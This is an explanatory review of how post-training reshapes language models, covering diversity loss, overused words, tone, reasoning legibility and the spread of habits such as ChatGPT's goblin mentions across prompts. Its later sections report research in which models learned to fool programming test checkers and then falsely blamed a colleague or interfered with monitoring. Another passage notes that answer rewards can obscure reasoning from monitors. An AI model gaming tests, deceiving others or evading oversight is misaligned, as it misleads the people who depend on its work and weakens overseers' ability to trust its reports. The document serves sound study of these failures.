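A reward that scores each response separately can't depend on how varied the responses are, because variety is a property of the whole policy. Training on such a reward can still greatly reduce variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained two base models to summarise text and follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models better at handling unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also made their outputs much less varied.

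Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a more complicated pattern than that result, which had made reward training in particular look responsible for lost variety. They studied Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt in fifteen tasks, turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between vectors. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

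| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In Think, nearly all the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated 2.3 million examples of reasoning from just two other models. Fine-tuning for Instruct started from that narrowed model but used more sources, and restored part of the variety. Preference training then removed much of it again. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reward training and lost little variety.

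Differences in rewards and starting points help reconcile the two studies. Kirk and colleagues used a reward learned from human preferences and measured the loss of variety relative to supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 also lost variety when it was trained on preferences after supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3's reward training, by contrast, relied largely on verifiable rewards and had no KL penalty. The RL-Zero versions may have kept their variety partly because they had learned less, since they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. Their high figure therefore doesn't show that this kind of training is harmless.

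The kind of reward also matters. Versions of RL-Zero rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and versions rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%. The same reward can also have opposite effects on different models. On the school maths problems, the reward stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct, while on most tasks it slightly increased variety in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left that it could hardly lose any more.

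Some of the variety is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes, which is an intended result of training. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part of the loss by measuring variety among correct answers only. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 57% to 64% on maths, but less than 10% on one of the programming tests. The narrowing among correct answers also reduces the benefit of sampling several times. Taking the most common of sixteen answers to each school maths problem raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's sixteen answers were nearly identical.

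A measure based on wording can miss a loss of variety in meaning. In story writing, Think scored 0.80 for variety of vocabulary, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model acting as judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

#### A preference for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who compare responses. They argue that people favour familiar text, even when it is no better. Equal scores would preserve the responses' original probability ratio, but if raters prefer typical text, equally good responses no longer get equal scores. Zhang and colleagues write the score as:

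r(y) = u(y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here u is the real quality of the response, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α, which has nothing to do with the learning rate, is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · e^(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with the probabilities in the second column:

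| Joke | γ = 1 (no preference for typical text) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

A weaker KL penalty strengthens the effect because it raises γ. On this account, training accidentally rewards typical outputs, which reduces their variety.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the preference using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 and 0.65 using probabilities from two different base models. The direction of the effect is clear, but these values can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clearer explanation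 may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of the estimate reflects the raters' good judgement.

This explanation also cannot account for the largest loss in Think, which happened before training used any preferences or rewards. It applies best to stages like the preference training of Instruct.

Asking for several answers at once recovers some of the lost variety. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke at a time, a variety score rose from 30.0 to 62.5. Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised it to 58.8, so the probabilities added little. They accounted for a larger share of the gain for poems, which scored 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for lists and 21.9 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the *Verbalized Sampling* method did about as well as, or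 worse than, the paper's own prompt for many answers. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, but they tested making Think answer without reasoning first, not asking for several answers. The gains from asking for several answers show that trained models can still produce responses they rarely give to an ordinary request.

The loss of variety differs widely in size between models and tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and the models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the preferred option's logit was more than 14 above the alternative's, which makes it over a million times as likely. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending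 on the model and dataset, outputs are sometimes more varied than the texts they should resemble.

### Vocabulary

Soon after chatbots became popular, readers began to associate words such as "delve" and "underscore" with them. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the cause by comparing a small Llama model before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The table shows how many times some words appeared per million.

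| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Each version wrote a little over two million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means only one or two uses. The more than eightyfold rise in "nuanced" is therefore much less certain than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". "Radar" probably has nothing to do with style, since several abstracts were about radar and only the trained version stayed on topic.

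Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, one with many of the words and one with few. Because companies often hire raters in poorer countries, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used. After the researchers removed careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained. People chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

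Training can amplify a small preference. Reward models usually assume that the odds of choosing one response over another are e raised to the difference between their scores. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference of log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. At the optimum with β at 0.1, a text with many of the words would become about 2.6 times (e^0.96) as likely relative to one with few. A 29-fold rise, like that in the rate of "underscore", would require β below 0.03. The preference for any one word is probably even weaker, because the paired texts differed in several words. Unless Meta's raters had much stronger preferences, those preferences probably explain only part of the increase.

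The word "nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation. When the version with more of the words included "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers, as "delve" does. They noticed the difference only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

Models therefore probably overuse certain words partly because training accidentally rewarded them, but the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other changes Meta made. Meta's preference training also used direct preference optimisation, not reinforcement learning. The evidence on other habits of phrasing is weaker. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the overuse of corrections such as "not a tool but a partner" mainly to human feedback, but acknowledges that it compared trained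 models only with human writers, not with base models.

Models pick up some repeated words by imitating their training data. Language models often reuse a few character names in their stories, such as Elara or Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training. Someone who saw only the finished model might well have blamed a reward, which was the actual cause of the creature words that OpenAI investigated.

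### Tone

Tone is harder to count than words. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, inferred it from choices between honesty and kindness. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that the speaker thinks deserves only one star out of five. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted a model from psychology, in which the probability of choosing a description is proportional to:

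e^(a · (w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · presentation))

Information is the log-probability that the listener works out the true number of stars. Kindness is the average number of stars the listener infers. Presentation measures how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each aim counts, and a controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

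For example, suppose a listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.8 and 1.2 stars on average, while for "not amazing" the probability of one star is 0.3 and the average is 2.3. With weights of 0.8 on information, 0.2 on kindness and 0 on presentation, "terrible" scores 0.06 and "not amazing" scores −0.50. With 0.4 on information and 0.6 on kindness, they score 0.63 and 0.90, so the softer phrase scores higher. Fitting the formula means estimating the weights from many such choices.

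The researchers measured these weights repeatedly while training a Qwen model and a Llama model on two sets of preferences, using either direct preference optimisation or PPO with a reward model, for a total of eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, so stopping halfway would have avoided little of the change, and comparing the models midway and at the end would have missed most of it.

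Preferences that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information more than preferences that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness did. Preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness generally led to more weight on kindness. Qwen still put more weight on information and Llama more on presentation, whichever preferences and method the researchers used.

Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its original training data may matter more than the preferences. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the developers had already given both models instruction training, and that training could have caused the lasting difference. The similarity between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward model for PPO was trained on parts of the same two sets of preferences.

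The scenarios tested something other than the training task, so the change in tone appeared on unrewarded prompts. The tone itself may still have been rewarded, because the raters could see how kind or blunt each reply was. The developers may even have wanted a shift towards kindness when they trained on preferences for harmless replies. These possibilities make tone the hardest of these features to assign to a single case.

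### Reasoning that nobody scores

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting markers around its reasoning, but deliberately left the content of the reasoning out of the reward. The reasoning became harder to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training on large amounts of text in both languages.

When training the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. Reasoning with a fifth of its words in another language would therefore lose 0.2. If a correct answer scores 1, mixing languages that much would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The new reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

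The small loss in accuracy could mean that language mixing had helped the model reach correct answers, so that training accidentally rewarded it. But the loss could also have occurred if mixing was harmless and the extra term diverted some of the training away from accuracy. Language mixing could therefore equally be unrewarded behaviour that happened to accompany correct answers.

R1-Zero also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" in answers to maths questions before any reward training. Reward training made this existing habit more common.

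Liu and colleagues also found that responses in which R1-Zero reconsidered its work weren't necessarily more accurate. Reconsidering could still help, because a model may do it more on hard questions. Only comparing answers to the same question, with and without reconsidering, could show whether training accidentally rewarded it.

It is still unknown whether unscored reasoning loses variety as answers do. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring how varied Think's answers were. When they made the model skip its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 32% on one programming test and on geometry problems, but its answers were almost as uniform as before. Their uniformity therefore doesn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning first.

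*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewards for the final answer can also make the reasoning less informative to someone monitoring the model.

It is hard to say how much less readable reasoning has become, because researchers measure readability in different ways. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies ask whether a person could follow the text but use a language model as the judge, while others have people check it. A strong judge can overlook a missing step that a weaker reader could not supply, since each sentence may still follow smoothly from the last. A reward for the final answer does not encourage the model to write that step down if it can reach the answer without doing so.

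## Does behaviour rewarded in one context appear in others?

Developers usually place a system prompt before the user's message to set the model's role and tone, so the same model can be a terse coding assistant in one place and a cheerful tutor in another. A reward may apply in only one of these contexts, but the habits it produces may also appear under prompts where they were not rewarded. The best-known case began with a chatbot that kept mentioning goblins.

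### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI received complaints that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit was easy to notice in GPT-5.4 a few months later. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including one describing ovens as "filthy little goblins".

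Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses. The prompt may explain some of that gap, since a request for playful language can lead even a model with no special training to mention odd creatures.

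OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses produced during reinforcement training. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI also tracked how often both words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

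OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded responses contain the tic, developers reuse model responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then imitates them. The examples for GPT-5.5 included many with "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had in a comparison that excluded Nerdy responses. OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

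### Rewarded in one place, unrewarded in another

The target behaviour was playfulness. Within the Nerdy context, creature words look like accidentally rewarded behaviour, since responses containing them scored higher. The audit leaves some doubt because it compared different responses, and those mentioning goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Swapping "goblin" for a duller word and scoring the response again would show whether the score depended on the word itself. This reward didn't apply outside the Nerdy context, so goblins there count as behaviour on unrewarded prompts.

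Shared weights could explain why mentions of goblins rose by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose a reply has a 3% chance of mentioning a goblin with the prompt and a 0.04% chance without it. If we treat each reply as a single choice and training raises the logit for mentioning a goblin by 1.1 in both contexts, the chances become about 8.5% and 0.12%. Both roughly triple, although the first rises by about 5.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.08. We would therefore expect nearly equal proportional rises if training raised the logit almost as much without the prompt as with it. A habit can spread to other contexts in this way and still be heavily concentrated in one personality.

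### How far does the reuse of responses confound this?

Imitation could also explain the mentions of goblins. If a response written under the Nerdy prompt becomes a training example without that prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, even if the reward only changed behaviour under the Nerdy prompt.

A new model may inherit both the reward and the examples, so comparing successive models can't separate their effects on the rise in GPT-5.5. The rates tracked during training are better evidence. If they come from a single run of reward training, examples added at another stage can't have caused a rise within that run. But replies without the Nerdy prompt were presumably scored by other rewards, and one of those might have slightly favoured creature words.

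Four training runs from the same starting model would settle the matter. Researchers would count goblins only in replies without the Nerdy prompt:

| | No reused responses | Reused responses included |
|---|---|---|
| No Nerdy reward | Background rate | Effect of imitation |
| Nerdy reward | Spread from the reward | Both together |

The difference between the two runs without reused responses would measure how far the reward's effect spreads by itself. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a decline in later models wouldn't show which change was responsible.

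In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to imitate answers that mentioned goblins, with no reward, using one system prompt at a time. After training with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, mentions of goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that sentence than under other prompts, so the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

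Earlier training changed this in another experiment, where the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued training on the same kind of examples with a distinctive system prompt. The table gives the share of replies that mentioned goblins, averaged over three distinctive system prompts.

| Training | Under the distinctive prompt | Under other prompts |
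|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Goblins appeared in 68% of replies under other prompts, but would have appeared in only about 47% if the effects of the two stages had simply added up. Training under the Nerdy prompt hardly spread by itself, yet it added more than 20 points under other prompts once the model already mentioned goblins in ordinary replies. Besides adding goblins directly, reused responses may therefore make later training under the Nerdy prompt spread further. If so, nobody could neatly separate OpenAI's goblins into those due to the reward and those due to imitation.

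However, reward training can spread a behaviour to other contexts without reusing responses. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on programming problems with a faulty checker, which gave full marks if a test function written by the model itself ran without an error. The model exploited the checker in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. But only the system prompt differed between the two contexts. Every problem still mentioned the test function by name, and that was probably the feature that mattered most.

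### Questions with two tags

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, obtained what looks like the opposite result. They trained a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, on identical sets of multiple-choice science questions headed either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and rewarded correct answers only under tag A. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under tag A and fell from 40% to zero under tag B. Rewarding correct answers only under tag B reversed the pattern.

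This happened because of how they had prepared the model. Before giving any reward, they fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name. After this stage, the model replied as each character about half the time, whichever tag it saw.

Such a model is close to a mixture of conditional policies, each of which specifies what to do in every context:

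π(y | x) = w₁ · π₁(y | x) + w₂ · π₂(y | x)

Here π₁ is Alice, π₂ is Bob, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. If training can change only the weights, each through its own logit η, then:

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

rᵢ is the average score of policy i on the training prompts, and R is the average score of the whole mixture. Suppose each character is right 60% of the time when it answers. Under tag A, Alice averages 0.6 and Bob 0, so with equal weights R is 0.3. Alice's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate, and this continues until Alice has nearly all the weight. Accuracy under tag A doubles from 30% to 60%. Under tag B it falls from 30% to zero, because Alice refuses there. The formula contains no scores from tag B, so nothing in the training opposes the fall.

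Measured accuracy less than doubled because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers in preliminary runs, accuracy under tag A did double, from 30% to 60%.

The result is less of an opposite to the goblins than it seems. Training changed which character the model adopted, and that change carried over completely to tag B. Performance diverged only because Alice behaves differently under the two tags. A variant of the experiment makes this clearer by distinguishing the policies by language instead of name. A model that reasoned in English answered under tag A and refused under tag B, and a model that reasoned in Chinese did the reverse. Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers under tag B and ignored the language:

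| | Reasoning in Chinese | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tag B (rewarded) | 42% → 97% | 38% → 87% |
| Tag A (not rewarded) | 40% → 95% | 55% → 11% |

Reasoning in Chinese, an unrewarded habit, spread almost completely to the other context, while the behaviour the reward was meant to increase nearly disappeared there.

The effect persisted in a larger model and without the tags. In a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the rewarded tag and fell to zero under the other. Without tags, when the two contexts were science questions and reading-comprehension questions, rewarding reading comprehension reduced accuracy on science from 36.5% to zero.

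The starting models had no policy that answered in both contexts. Suppose a third character, Carol, answered under both tags. Under tag A, she would earn as much as Alice, so the reward would not favour either of them. In the simplified model of Barzdukas and colleagues, whichever of the two was more common would then increase its lead, as happens with equally rewarded responses. If Carol began with most of the weight, training on tag A would leave the model answering well under tag B.

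Another of their experiments shows this dependence on the starting mixture. They tagged questions with years and fine-tuned a model on examples from three characters. One refused questions dated after 2024 and supplied 80% of the examples, another refused those dated after 2025 and supplied 15%, and the third refused those dated after 2026 and supplied 5%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions dated 2025, which both the 2025 and the 2026 character could give. After this training, 81% of the replies came from the 2025 character. The 2026 character would have received the same reward and would also have answered questions dated 2026, but it was rarer at the start.

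Ordinary models are probably more like Carol, because varied training gives them general ways of answering. The researchers describe their own models as deliberately artificial. Their experiments show that reward in one context can destroy performance in another, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What decides between spread and separation?

Whether a habit spreads to other contexts depends partly on how differently the model represents those contexts, which may not match how different they look to a person. For each system prompt, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity at the end of the input, just before it replies, over 10,000 web texts. They then measured how far this average was from the average with no system prompt. Across 120 trained models, covering four habits and 15 training prompts, habits learned under more distant prompts were more likely to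 stay confined to those prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The researchers also tested whether bringing prompts closer together makes a habit spread more. They used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under the nerdy-mentor sentence as it would with no system prompt, then taught it a habit. The gap in behaviour between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 18.5 points to about zero for exploiting tests, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Closeness seems to cause spread, but how much depends heavily on the habit.

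Even an irrelevant detail in the prompt can become part of the context a trait depends on. In supervised experiments, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that adding the same irrelevant sentence to every training prompt could weaken a trait wherever that sentence was missing. Rewording a fixed prompt in thousands of ways often restored the trait. In one set-up, however, irrelevant sentences made traits spread more, and each result came from a single training run.

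The scores can also train a model to behave differently in different contexts. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model can learn separate policies when contexts are easy to distinguish and require conflicting behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a behaviour after a cue and penalised it without the cue. The behaviour then appeared mostly after the cue, with some spread to similar prompts. OpenAI's account mentions no penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy context.

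Developers can discourage a habit from spreading to other contexts without knowing which habit to penalise. A normal KL penalty covers only the training prompts, so Zhao and colleagues added one for changes in the model's replies with no system prompt. Qwen models fine-tuned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so under other prompts 4.5% of the time with the penalty and 39.4% without it. The penalty did not weaken the habit under the training prompt. In the programming task, a similar penalty cut the exploit to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, including the training prompt, so it prevented the behaviour rather than confining it to that prompt.

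The other main influence is what the model already does in each context. In the multiplication task of Li and colleagues, a problem that accepts or rejects a wrong answer has more influence on the other problems if the model already gives that answer often on that problem. As a rough rule, the answer becomes more common overall if the share of its probability that lies on accepting problems exceeds the model's pass rate. If a quarter of the problems accept the answer and the model gives it equally often on every problem, the share is 25%. In their main experiment, earlier training had concentrated the answer on the accepting problems, so the share was about 68%. At a pass rate of 50%, the answer would become less common with a share of 25% and more common with a share of 68%. The rule omits other effects of similar size, so it gives only the likely direction of change.

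Mentions of goblins differ from those wrong answers because a reward that ignores creature words doesn't make them less frequent. They also required no new ability, since a creature metaphor fits into almost any reply, whereas Alice gave no correct answers under tag B that training could strengthen.

The distance between prompts still suggests that mentions of goblins should have stayed confined to the Nerdy personality, as they mostly did in Zhao and colleagues' small models. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured spread differently. If an untrained model mentions goblins in 0.01% of its replies, a rate of 0.4% under other prompts is a fortyfold increase. That is a large spread on OpenAI's proportional measure, but it barely changes a gap measured in percentage points.

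## Can rewarding a narrow behaviour change a model's wider conduct?

Strengthening one behaviour in training might also make a model more likely to do something quite different, which would be more worrying than a single habit, such as using goblin metaphors, spreading to new contexts. Researchers first saw this in supervised fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to imitate insecure code. It then gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers intended. The effect became known as emergent misalignment.

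That model learned by imitation. Whether reward can do the same needs a separate experiment.

### Learning to cheat on programming tests

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models, either in the prompt or through invented documents, about ways to fool the automated tests that score their programs. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming tasks where these tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming. The training rewarded cheating by accident, since the tests were meant to reward working programs, but it never rewarded the misconduct outside programming.

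Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of two open models, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A model earned four points if its program passed the tests and one for setting out its reasoning in the required format. It could also pass the tests without a correct program by using one of three tricks, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran.

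In one set-up, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most strengths of the KL penalty. In the other set-up, the models were first trained on roughly 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the tricks, and the prompt didn't mention the tricks. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misconduct. The table shows all four runs that learned to cheat from documents alone and the four highest-scoring runs that used prompts alone. Only one of these eight runs had a KL penalty.

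| Model and source of the tricks | Average of six tests | Falsely blaming a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 7B, prompt, with a KL penalty | 4.3% | 18% | 1.6% |
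| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |

Most of the Olmo models' misconduct occurred on a single test. In the worst run, the model blamed a colleague 65% of the time but misbehaved on only 2.4% of the other tests on average. This change is serious, but it is hardly a general shift towards misconduct. Several models also became more likely to interfere with attempts to monitor them.

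These rates need a comparison, because any further training might change a model's conduct. Golechha and colleagues therefore trained other copies in the same way on tests that the tricks couldn't fool. Of the models trained on documents, Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less certain, even though it had the highest misconduct scores, because its comparison model's misconduct had also risen. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed in the prompted set-up. When the researchers accidentally combined documents with prompts, this model learned to cheat, but its misconduct fell.

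The documents caused some of the misconduct. Before any reward training, the documents alone had made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B score significantly worse, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect in their model. In the prompted set-up, the prompt forbade the tricks, so the reward also favoured ignoring an instruction. A habit of ignoring instructions could cause misconduct in many situations without any deeper change in the model.

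The reproduction also used a stricter judge, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear malice. The original judge sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misaligned, so part of the difference from Anthropic's result may come from the scoring. However, the researchers usually tested each model just after its cheating peaked, which may make the effect look larger than it would at other times. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Olmo 32B to imitate insecure code, and its average rose by about four points. Rewarding cheating therefore seems able to affect these models about as much as training them to imitate insecure code, but not reliably.

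### Does training strengthen a character?

Shared weights explain how training on one prompt can affect the answer to another, but not why cheating on a programming test should go with blaming a colleague rather than with better grammar. One proposed answer is that the model learned both kinds of dishonesty from human writing, in which people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar hypothesis by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. Under this hypothesis, a model learns to write as many kinds of character during its initial training, and strengthening one behaviour then selects a character who behaves that way, along with that character's other traits.

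The idea resembles the experiment with Alice and Bob, in which rewarding correct answers under one tag selected a character who refused under the other. It can be written in the same form. Suppose each character c has a weight w and its own chance of cheating. If training can change only the weights, and keeps only the responses that cheat, each weight becomes:

new w(c) = w(c) · P(cheat | c) / P(cheat)

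where P(cheat) is the average over all the characters. The following figures are invented.

| | Careful character | Dishonest character |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 98% | 2% |
| Cheats on programming tests | 1% | 50% |
| Misbehaves elsewhere | 0.1% | 20% |
| Weight after training | 49% | 51% |

Misconduct outside programming rises from about 0.5% to 10%, although training never involved it. This happens because the dishonest character, despite starting with little weight, produced half of the responses that cheated.

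A model can also earn the same reward if the careful character learns to cheat on programming tests while the weight given to each character stays the same. The rest of the model's conduct then need not change. Which of the two solutions a model reaches presumably depends on how strongly it already links cheating with other misconduct, and on how easily it can treat programming tests as a special case. This could explain why the same training affected Olmo and GPT-OSS so differently, though nobody has shown that it does. It would also explain why documents alone did harm, if reading about models that cheat gives more weight to such characters before the model receives any reward.

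### Pairing two traits in documents

Hahm and colleagues tested one part of this account, the claim that a model can learn from reading that two traits belong together. They invented three characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. The researchers mixed these with ordinary web text and trained two open models to predict the text, as in a model's first training.

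They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two traits. For Ducky, the answers explained science in the rubber-duck style. Finally, they looked for the other trait in 100 answers to questions that invited it.

| Training | How often the second trait appeared |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the first trait only | 0% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on the first trait | 23% to 93% |
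| Documents, then fine-tuning on a similar trait that the documents hadn't paired with it | 0% to 10% |

Hahm and colleagues call such a link a behavioural coupling. The second and fourth rows rule out the simplest alternatives. Training on rubber-duck explanations alone doesn't make a model hostile to friendship, and further fine-tuning doesn't by itself bring out what the documents contained. After training on documents about Quanquer, a model fine-tuned to be enthusiastic about chemistry talked about conquest 10% of the time, while one fine-tuned to be enthusiastic about artificial intelligence never did.

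Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of its answers. In equivalent experiments with Quanquer and Acaciawl, the third trait appeared in 71% and 100% of answers, respectively. A language model had searched the training documents and found none that described the first and third traits together.

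The first trait brought out the second even without fine-tuning. When the researchers used only a system prompt to elicit the first trait, models exposed to the documents showed the second in 45% to 56% of their answers, depending on the character. The link must therefore already have been in the model. The researchers could break it by first training the model away from the second trait, which then never appeared, but this required knowing what the trait was.

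However, the documents also explicitly linked the two traits. The instructions for Acaciawl's documents specified that anyone whose favourite animal isn't the owl has no particular love of acacias. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics for the sake of conquest. So the models learned the selectivity in the table's last row partly from the text. Ordinary writing rarely states such rules, and it is unclear how strong a coupling would be without them.

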